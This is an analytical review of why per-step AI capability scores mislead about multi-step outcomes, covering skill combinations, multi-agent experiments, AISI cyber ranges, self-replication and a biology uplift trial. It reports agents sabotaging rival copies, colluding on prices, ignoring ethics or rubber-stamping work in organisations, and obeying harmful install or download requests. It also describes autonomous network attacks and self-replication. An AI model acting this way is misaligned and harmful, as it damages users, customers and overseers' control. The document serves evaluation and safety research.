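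A model's success rate also depends on the kind of work. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that rapid gains continued on some tasks, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. A rate estimated from coding tasks is a poor guide to a chain that also requires choosing a target or deciding when to stop.

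### The same step inside a longer task

Multiplying separate scores also assumes that a step is as easy inside a long task as in a short test. Several experiments contradict this.

Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The first 24 steps of each 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. Across 100 problems with eight runs each, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem and in 573 when another 24 followed. The accuracy of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 31.5 percentage points when its problems grew from 48 steps to 96. For both models, the largest cause of the drop was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. The models did arithmetic and used no tools, so the effect may differ in size for agents.

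A model's accuracy on each task can fall when it is given several at once, even if the tasks don't depend on each other. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several into one prompt. With ten difficult science questions together, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each fell by about 7 percentage points. Models spent less reasoning on each question as the number of questions grew, and accuracy fell most on those that needed the most reasoning. If a similar drop lowered the success rate of each step in a ten-step chain from 99% to 92%, the chance of completing all ten would fall from 90% to 43%.

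Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, adding one number per turn. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered directly, got the first addition right almost every time, but within 15 turns it had lost the total in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. This did not happen with Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, equivalent to about one error in 10,000 additions.

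All these effects mean that multiplying scores from short tests overstates what an agent can do, but recovery from errors has the opposite effect and sometimes outweighs them. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The product rule implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on 22%. The paper concludes that reliability generally falls faster than the product rule implies, but its averages over ten models do not support that. They fell from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on long ones, where the product rule gives 34%, and did not fall further on the longest tasks. A survey of the field, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right.

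### The range that separate scores leave open

Even if every score carried over perfectly to the full attack, the attack's success rate could still vary widely. Suppose testers try ten skills against the same ten offices, and each skill works against nine of them, so every score is 90%. If the same office blocks every skill, an attack that needs all ten skills succeeds 90% of the time. If each office blocks a different skill, the attack never succeeds. If the failures are independent, it succeeds 35% of the time.

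For n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits on a single attempt are

max(0, p₁ + ... + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(success) ≤ min(p₁, ..., pₙ)

If each of ten steps succeeds 97% of the time, the probability of completing the chain is between 70% and 97%, which might be narrow enough to act on. At 70% per step, a score that people call moderate, the range is 0% to 70%. Retries, a second route or a human helper can raise the true probability above the upper limit. To narrow the range, an evaluator has to find out which steps the attack needs, what can replace them and how often they fail together. Separate scores for each step don't provide that information.

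## Experiments that join harmless tools, models and agents

Evaluators can get some of this information by running the parts separately and together, then comparing the results. Researchers have done this with add-ons for a single agent and with groups of agents. Combining the parts often made harm more likely, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models, and for some it was zero.

### Why an agent holds all its skills' permissions at once

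An agent skill is an installable package that equips an agent for a particular job. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources. A skill for PDF forms, for example, contains instructions for filling them in and a small program that lists a form's fields. At startup the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill, and it loads the full instructions only when a task needs them. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and people share skills through public registries.

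All the skills run inside one agent, usually without being isolated from each other. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user. This list only adds approvals, since "every tool remains callable" while the skill is active. The agent therefore holds the approvals of every active skill at once, though users can block particular tools.

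Anthropic advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source before installing it. This is sensible, but auditing one package cannot reveal what it will do when combined with another.

### Risky pairs in a real registry

*When Safe Skills Collide* checks 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, for eight powers, such as reading files, sending data over the network, starting programs and using passwords or other credentials. Its policy forbids ten combinations of these powers. One is the pair from the office example, reading files and sending data. Another is writing files and starting programs, which could give an intruder a hidden way back in.

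A program searched each skill's code and description for signs of the eight powers. It found a forbidden combination in 869 individual skills. The other 651 passed. Of the 211,575 pairs they can form, 47,075 (22%) had a forbidden combination between the two skills, most often reading files and sending data.

The 22% is far too high as an estimate of real risk, because the program matched words as well as code. A phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as access to credentials. The researchers sampled 20 matches for each of the ten combinations. Two language models labelled each sampled match, and then a person made the final decision, accepting it only if the powers were real and the harm was plausible. They found that 18% of matches were valid (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%), after weighting for how common each combination was. Only 2 of the 20 matches for the combination of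 reading files and sending data were valid.

This implies that about 4% of the pairs are risky, if the matches for one pair tend to be right or wrong together. Without that assumption, the share is at most about 7%. The person saw the models' labels before deciding, which may have biased the result. Even at 4%, a user who picked ten skills at random from those that passed would have nearly two risky pairs on average, because ten skills form 45 pairs.

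By the same program's count, though, single skills are the larger problem. Of all the pairs that the 1,520 skills could form, 82% include at least one skill that the program flagged on its own. Only 4% have a forbidden combination that arises only from the pairing. The program's errors affect both figures. The researchers did not measure how often people install both skills in a pair, so their results do not show how common the risk is in use.

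### What nine models did with a risky pair

An agent that has a forbidden combination may never use it. The researchers took three pairs of real skills that together would let an agent download a program from the internet and run it. They directly asked nine models to do so, with nine trials per model.

| Model | Refused | Downloaded only | Complied fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
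| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The researchers counted the commands that the Claude models issued. The other six models had no tools, so the researchers judged whether their written replies complied. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable.

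A further test suggests that the pairs of skills did not cause this behaviour. The researchers gave the six non-Claude models the same request and changed only the skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The test was small and left out the Claude models. It also could not show whether the skills made the action possible, because the six models had no tools. In the main trials, the Claude models had a command line whichever skills were present. The researchers measured each model's willingness to obey an explicit request.

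That willingness depended on how they presented the skills. In an earlier round, they described the powers in the abstract, and Sonnet 4.6 attempted something forbidden in 10 of 27 trials, while Haiku 4.5 did in 4 of 27. When they used the text of real skills, Sonnet made no attempts in 80 trials, and Haiku obeyed the download request every time. A ranking of the two models based on the abstract version would therefore have been wrong for the realistic one.

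### The same cases with one skill and with both

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* tests combination more directly. It uses 150 cases, each pairing a skill that only finds things with a skill that changes things, such as access permissions, device settings or scheduled jobs. Nine models each ran every case five times in each condition.

| Condition | Average rate of harm | Lowest and highest model |
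|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Finding skill alone | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Changing skill alone | 1.4% | 0.7% and 1.7% |
| Both, with neutral instructions | 33.6% | 0% and 91.5% |
| Both, with instructions to use both | 35.9% | 0.7% and 92.5% |

A run counted as harmful only if the agent found a target with one skill and then changed that same target with the other. This scoring rule partly explains the near-zero rates for single skills. The rates with both skills are more informative, because a model with both could still stop. The neutral instructions described an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to link the skills in a harmful way. Explicit instructions raised the average by only about two points, so most of the harm occurred without them.

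Few of the models were close to the average. With neutral instructions, DeepSeek-V4 reached 91.5%, MiniMax-M2.7 75.5%, GPT-5.5 48.1% and GPT-5.4 4.4%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 were 1.3% and 0%, slightly lower than with the changing skill alone, so adding the finding skill did not raise the risk for these two models.

Each model faced the same cases with and without the second skill, so combining the skills caused the increase for the other seven models. The experiment did not measure how severe the harm would be, because the files, devices and schedules were simulated and every success counted equally. It also did not measure how often such cases arise, because the researchers designed each pair of skills to fit together.

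The paper also sketches how such risks might add up. The risk of one path through an agent's skills is the chance that the agent takes the path, multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. The paper combines the risks of many paths with the same formula as for independent retries, so 1,000 paths with a 0.1% risk each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful outcome. The paper calls this an approximation, and the test results suggest that the paths are not independent. Opus 4.5 completed none of its 750 neutral runs and DeepSeek-V4 completed most of its own, so a model that takes one such path will probably take many others. If the same rare circumstance triggered all 1,000 paths, the chance of at least one harmful outcome would be 0.1%.

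### Endorsements and approvals

In another test from the same paper, five models each decided 401 times whether to install a harmful skill. They installed it 1.1% of the time on average, but 83.9% of the time after a security-review skill had approved it. Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 100%, although it had never completed the harmful chain in the neutral runs. A model's resistance to one kind of combination is thus a poor guide to its resistance to another. However, this test is closer to deceiving the agent than to combining harmless parts, since the installed skill was harmful from the start and the review was wrong.

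The remaining test measured how often ten models approved 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and staffing. They approved 15.7% when the surrounding text was unrelated, 27.0% when it was an ordinary description of a related task with no advisory skill involved, and 34.0% when an advisory skill had given an assessment that sounded like authorisation. More than half of the increase therefore occurred without an advisory skill. In 52 cases that allowed a finer comparison, the approval rate was 18.4% when an advisory skill reported only plain findings, compared with 35.1% for the ordinary description. The wording seems to have mattered more than the presence of a second skill.

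### Combinations that a list of permissions would miss

An agent can also cause harm by combining information, even if it never gains a forbidden pair of powers. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes an assistant with tools for reading a user's bank statements, calendar, contacts and search history. Each result reveals little alone, but the agent may combine them and disclose something private while trying to give a complete answer, even if nobody has attacked the system or tampered with a tool. For instance, payments to a clinic, a weekly appointment and a search for side effects could reveal an illness to a colleague who had only asked when the user was free. A permissions policy would not catch the inference, because all four tools only read data.

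Tests of working software also provide some evidence. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tested 20 widely used open-source agent applications with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study of this kind, also on 20 open-source applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed security flaws (83%) appeared only when the agent used several tools. That share is probably higher than it would be for agents in general. *ChainFuzzer*, for example, tested only applications that combine tools and used a method designed to find flaws that span them.

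Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people could misuse a combination of individually safe models at much higher rates than either model alone.

### What a group of agents can do

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, separate agents searched assigned parts of the core code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21.

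Most of that gap comes from differences in token use and instructions rather than from teamwork. The group used 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, while the separate agents used 6.5 million. The separate agents also had instructions to focus on the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. They found only 12 flaws in common, and the group missed 9 that the separate agents found. An evaluator who tried only one arrangement would have missed flaws that the other found.

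The agents in Anthropic's experiment searched for flaws, a task that is easy to divide, and no agent's success depended on another's. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) argues that real attacks probably gain more from coordination, because many agents can act before a defender responds and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for. This argument is plausible, and Anderson points to an incident in which agents used one another's exploits, but Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

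When agents did depend on each other, groups often performed worse than one agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups had the same facts between them, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models between 17% and 36%.

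### Harm that nobody in the group intended

Anthropic's researchers also asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. They soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabled rival accounts and planted software that kept shutting down their rivals' work. This harm depended on the combination, because a lone agent would have had no rivals to sabotage. It also depended on the model, since the agents agreed a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

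In a simulated market, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices by watching the public listings. Customers faced a cartel even though each agent was only pursuing profit, which is a normal goal.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. This matters when one agent checks another. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions, adding an independent reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the share that gets past both to 1%, but adding one that misses the same actions would leave it at 10%.

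In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a model working alone with several copies of it working as an organisation. They used 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Ten required business proposals for scenarios drawn from US enforcement cases, and two required software. In one software task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

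With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than lone agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In a blind rating of 74 sampled proposals, people gave the lone agent an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the organisations 0.38. Lone agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores. Judging from the transcripts, the rest seems to have arisen because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics, and the others sometimes stopped emailing a colleague who objected. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

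The comparison is fairly good. Both sides used the same model, and for the business proposals Shen and colleagues asked the lone agent to imagine a discussion among the same roles, so role-play alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap did not appear in every model. With the later Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on a task about recommending news articles. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly. A single agent's good conduct therefore carries over to a group in only some tasks, and testing the agent alone does not show which tasks those are.

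Developers seldom run such tests on groups of agents. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending Bench Arena, in developers' published reports on their models, apart from some basic ones in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.

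## Tests of single skills against tests of the complete task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the same models on single cybersecurity skills and on complete attacks, so the two sets of published results can be compared directly. The skill tests are self-contained tasks, while the complete attacks take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. If scores on single skills predicted success in complete attacks, a model with near-perfect scores on the tasks would be about as reliable on the ranges.

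### The tasks and the ranges

The suite has 95 self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). In a typical task, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag, so scoring is a simple check of whether the model produced it. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, based on timed attempts by people for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and six would take eight hours or more.

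AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that even the hardest of these tasks "only test specific skills in isolation". But a real attack can chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from a first look around to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Cooling Tower has 7 steps and includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

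Both are easier to attack than many real networks because the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model incurs no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

### Perfect on the tasks, unreliable on the ranges

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it never completed Cooling Tower. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest single tasks on every attempt. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

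OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed a token limit. But it completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI allowed the models 2.5 million tokens for each single task, a limit it says understates what they can do, and up to 100 million for each attempt at a range. The models still failed more often on the ranges, despite having up to 40 times as many tokens. However, AISI expects that they would do better with even more, so some attacks may have failed only because the models ran out of tokens.

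Single-task scores carry some information. On expert-level tasks, Digital Watch gives scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. In AISI's first round of range tests, the two higher-scoring models completed The Last Ones two and three times in ten, and GPT-5.4 never did. The scores separated the stronger models from the weaker one, but nobody could have used them to predict how often each model would finish.

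Perfect scores are even less informative. In item response theory, a model that solves every task has a capability well above the tasks' difficulty, but the score does not show how far above. AISI acknowledges that its longest tasks are too short to show how quickly the newest models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

### What the results imply per step

Suppose that every step of a range is equally hard and that the steps are independent. By the product rule, the success rate per step is then the completion rate raised to the power of one over the number of steps:

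The Last Ones: 0.6^(1/32) = 98.4%

Cooling Tower: 0.3^(1/7) = 84.2%

Neither per-step success rate predicts the model's result on the other range. At 98.4% per step, the model would complete all seven steps of Cooling Tower in 89% of attempts, but it did so in 30%. At 84.2% per step, it would complete The Last Ones about once in 250 attempts, but it did so in six out of ten. Its perfect score on the long single tasks would suggest that it completes both ranges nearly every time.

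Ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance, so the true completion rates could be quite different from 60% and 30%.

| Range | Completed | 95% confidence interval for the completion rate | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 95.9% to 99.6% |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 68% to 94% |

The completion rates overlap so much that the two ranges might be equally hard to finish. But the success rates per step do not overlap, because one attack has more than four times as many steps as the other. Chance alone therefore probably does not explain the difference between 98.4% and 84.2%.

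The assumption that all steps are equally hard is a more serious weakness. The designers of each range decide what counts as a step, and the steps in Cooling Tower may be longer. If the model succeeds at 98.4% of steps the size of those in The Last Ones, its results on Cooling Tower match those expected for an attack of about 75 such steps. Each of Cooling Tower's seven steps would then be as hard as about 11 steps in The Last Ones.

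A single obstacle could also explain the result. If the model always passed six steps of Cooling Tower and passed the seventh 30% of the time, it would complete the range as often as it would with seven equally difficult steps. Some evidence supports this explanation. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT systems in Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack operational technology.

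The earlier version's attempts at The Last Ones also fit rather poorly with the assumption that all steps are equally hard. That version finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, failed attempts would average about 12. The hardest steps might come late, though seven failures are too few to be sure.

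The figures of 98.4% and 84.2% are therefore just the completion rates in another form, and do not measure how reliable the model is at any actual step. To predict the outcome of a new attack, an evaluator would need each step's conditional success rate.

### Where multi-step attacks stop

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such rates on a much larger set of attacks. They started with 239 publicly known software flaws that an AI agent had already exploited individually. They arranged flaws from this set in chains of three inside simulated company networks, so that each break-in gave the attacker the access needed for the next. They kept 287 chains, each in four versions of the network, after an agent with notes on how to exploit each flaw had completed them. Four models then attempted all 1,148 versions without the notes.

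| Model | Passed the first flaw | Passed all three | First rate multiplied by itself three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

The first success rate overestimates how often each model completes the whole attack, because between a quarter and nearly half of the attempts that got in failed later, depending on the model. But assuming that all three flaws are equally hard and independent gives an estimate that is too low for every model, and by more than half for GPT-5.6-Luna.

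Kimi-K3 passed the first flaw 74% of the time, then passed each later one in about 87% of the attempts that reached it. The later flaws may have been easier, or the attempts that passed the first flaw may have come disproportionately from chains that suited the model throughout. The results can't distinguish these explanations, because each model reached a later flaw only after passing the earlier ones.

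Kimi-K3's completion rate also depended on the size of the network and on how much it was told, even though the flaws were the same throughout. When the researchers told it which programs to attack and which known flaws those programs had, it completed 60.8% of the chains in networks with about 7 visible machines and 50.2% of the same chains in networks with about 50. Across all the networks, it completed 55.7% of the chains with this information and 15.4% when given only the entry address and the goal.

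Jiang and colleagues compared several methods of joining flaws into chains, using an agent that had notes on how to exploit each flaw. When they joined flaws at random, the agent completed 4% of the chains. Many of the other chains failed because one break-in did not supply what the next needed. For example, an attacker who can only read files on a machine cannot launch an attack that requires running a program there. When the researchers matched what each flaw provided to what the next required, the agent completed 43.5% of the chains, and it completed 60% when they also checked practical conditions, such as which machines the network allowed to communicate.

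An agent could not complete 40% of the carefully matched chains, even after it had beaten every part separately. Some of those chains may still have been possible, since in a related check a second model completed 12 of 150 that the first had failed. The experiment supports the view that an evaluator needs to know how good the agent is at each part and also which parts connect, as in Spera's framework. Its main limitation is that the final benchmark contains only chains that an agent had already completed, so the models' completion rates would probably be lower on unscreened chains.

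Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks leads people to underestimate the risk. But the failures it describes would lead people to overestimate it, because single-task results would make the models look more capable than they are.

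### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI built it in five months with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design before the tests. AISI's earlier ranges had a planted route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had none, so there was no official list of steps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

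OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run was lost to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

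Scores on single tasks had given little warning of this difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the models on individual hacking skills.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 100% | 94% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Irregular: evasion | 52% | 51% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | none |

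Compounding could explain part of the contrast. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time would complete 20 independent steps only about 4% of the time. But to predict this, an evaluator would have needed to know how many such steps the attack required, and on Zero Energy the attacker had to discover the route.

Another possible explanation is that the newer models have an ability that the single tasks do not measure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's report that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. If an attack depends on inventing a technique, no combination of scores for known techniques will predict its success. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

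The two models had equal evasion scores, but one succeeded and the other failed. Evasion may have mattered less here because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI defenders to respond to an alarm. On a network with an alert security team, an evasion success rate of about half might matter more than any other result in the table.

The test had other limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. It also turned off a standard Windows protection, which did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations' networks, did not rely on cloud services.

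A router misconfiguration in the range also helped the attacking models. It let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The models therefore did not have to complete the whole attack that AISI intended, so the result is weaker evidence about long chains than it appears.

If all three models faced the same conditions, none of this explains the gap between them, but it does limit how far the result applies elsewhere. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". A test of a complete attack still covers only one target, and even 12 successes out of 12 are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

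### A five-step route through a working system

AISI has also used AI models to attack a system not designed as a test. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in a copy of the cloud platform that AISI's own researchers use. The copy had the same defences and monitoring as the real platform but no real data. AISI's engineers assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

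One model found a way to reach other users' work and data, using less than £150 in tokens. The route exploited a mistake in how the platform kept users apart, and it took five steps. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The same weakness existed in the real platform, and AISI has since fixed it.

The results depended heavily on how the engineers searched. Using a model to review the source code produced more reports of "high" and "critical" problems than the other methods, but many were less serious than the model's ratings indicated or impossible to exploit, sometimes because another part of the system already prevented the attack. Agents probing the running system found the five-step route, as did a security researcher working with a model. Severity ratings for individual problems thus gave too much weight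 to many harmless ones, while the serious attack depended on how several steps combined.

A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did, but a more advanced one detected some of their more aggressive actions, such as repeated attempts to take on other identities.

This case is more realistic than a range, but it is a single discovery. AISI did not publish how often the model would find the route again or how well it did on each step, so nobody can use the case to test a formula. The case does show that multi-step attacks of this kind can exist in a system run by specialists, and that an AI agent can find one cheaply.

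### Self-replication, where the parts looked harder than the whole

In the cyber tests, models usually did better on single tasks than on complete attacks. Research on self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself, has produced the opposite result, with models doing better on the complete task than tests of single skills suggested.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested some of their models on separate tasks that self-replication might require, and concluded that the models could do only a few of the important ones. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 AI systems on the complete task. Each system had to gain access to a second device, transfer its files, install and start the language model, and start the software that turns the model into an agent. An attempt counted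 as a success only if the copy ran separately and responded to messages. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. One system, with a model of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and another with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

Pan and colleagues also point out that even their most capable models ranked well below OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0 on many public leaderboards, which makes the disagreement puzzling. If weaker models can complete the whole task, either the developers' separate tasks included something that this version of self-replication does not need, or the way they ran the tests understated what the stronger models could do.

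Both are possible. Pan and colleagues note that the developers published too little about the software around their models for anyone to repeat the tests. The software that Pan and colleagues used prompted the system to plan three steps ahead and to identify what it still lacked, which may have helped. Their definition of self-replication is also fairly narrow. The system could reach the second device from the start, so it did not have to earn money, rent a server or hide from anyone. A model that had to do all of those things would face a much longer chain of steps. Pan and colleagues also tested different models from the developers, because they needed models whose files a system could copy, and the files of o1 and Gemini were not available.

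Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, covering systems available up to mid-2025. For autonomous replication, they found two studies with conflicting results and rated the evidence "speculative". They judged that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. They assessed each property separately, and list as a limitation that they did not model how several properties together would affect the risk.

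## Trials with people in biology

In the tests of hacking and self-replication, an AI system could attempt every step itself, but in biology it cannot. Someone who wanted to cause harm with a pathogen would need knowledge, a plan, materials and manual laboratory skill. A language model can explain, plan and advise on what to buy, but it cannot do the laboratory work. Trials in biology therefore test a person and a model together, and the result depends on which steps the person could not have managed alone.

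The effect of AI on how many novices succeed also depends on whether the same people tend to lack several skills at once. Suppose 10 novices in 100 have enough manual skill, and AI raises the number who can work out a usable plan from 50 to 100. If the two abilities are unrelated, the number who have both rises from 5 to 10. If all 10 novices with the manual skill could already plan, the number stays at 10. A test of planning alone would show the same improvement in both cases.

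### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

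The five tasks broadly resembled the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

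Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Even this was easier than a complete project. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so people who failed at cloning could still succeed at that task, and nobody had to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

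### A prediction from separate estimates

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues combined estimates for single tasks, much as an evaluator might combine capability scores.

| Core task | Assumed success without AI | Assumed success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% |
| Cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% |
| Product of the three | 13% | 31% |
| Researchers' estimate for all three | 18.8% | 40.4% |

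The researchers' estimates are higher than the products because they assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would be more likely to produce the virus. A separate survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it.

All these predictions were too high, and they all wrongly implied that AI would more than double the completion rate. The estimate for growing cells without AI was close to the actual 55.3%, but far fewer people than expected managed cloning or virus production. Because the estimates for single tasks were poor, the failure does not show whether the method of combining them would have worked with better estimates.

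### What the result excludes

With 4 successes in 77, the true completion rate for people like these, using these models for eight weeks, is unlikely to be above about 13%. That limit is well below the 40.4% the researchers planned for and the 27% the forecasters expected.

The confidence interval is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6, so the result does not show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even from a low base, a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried.

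### Differences on single steps

The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Among everyone enrolled, however, none of the differences in the four tasks after the pipetting exercise was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

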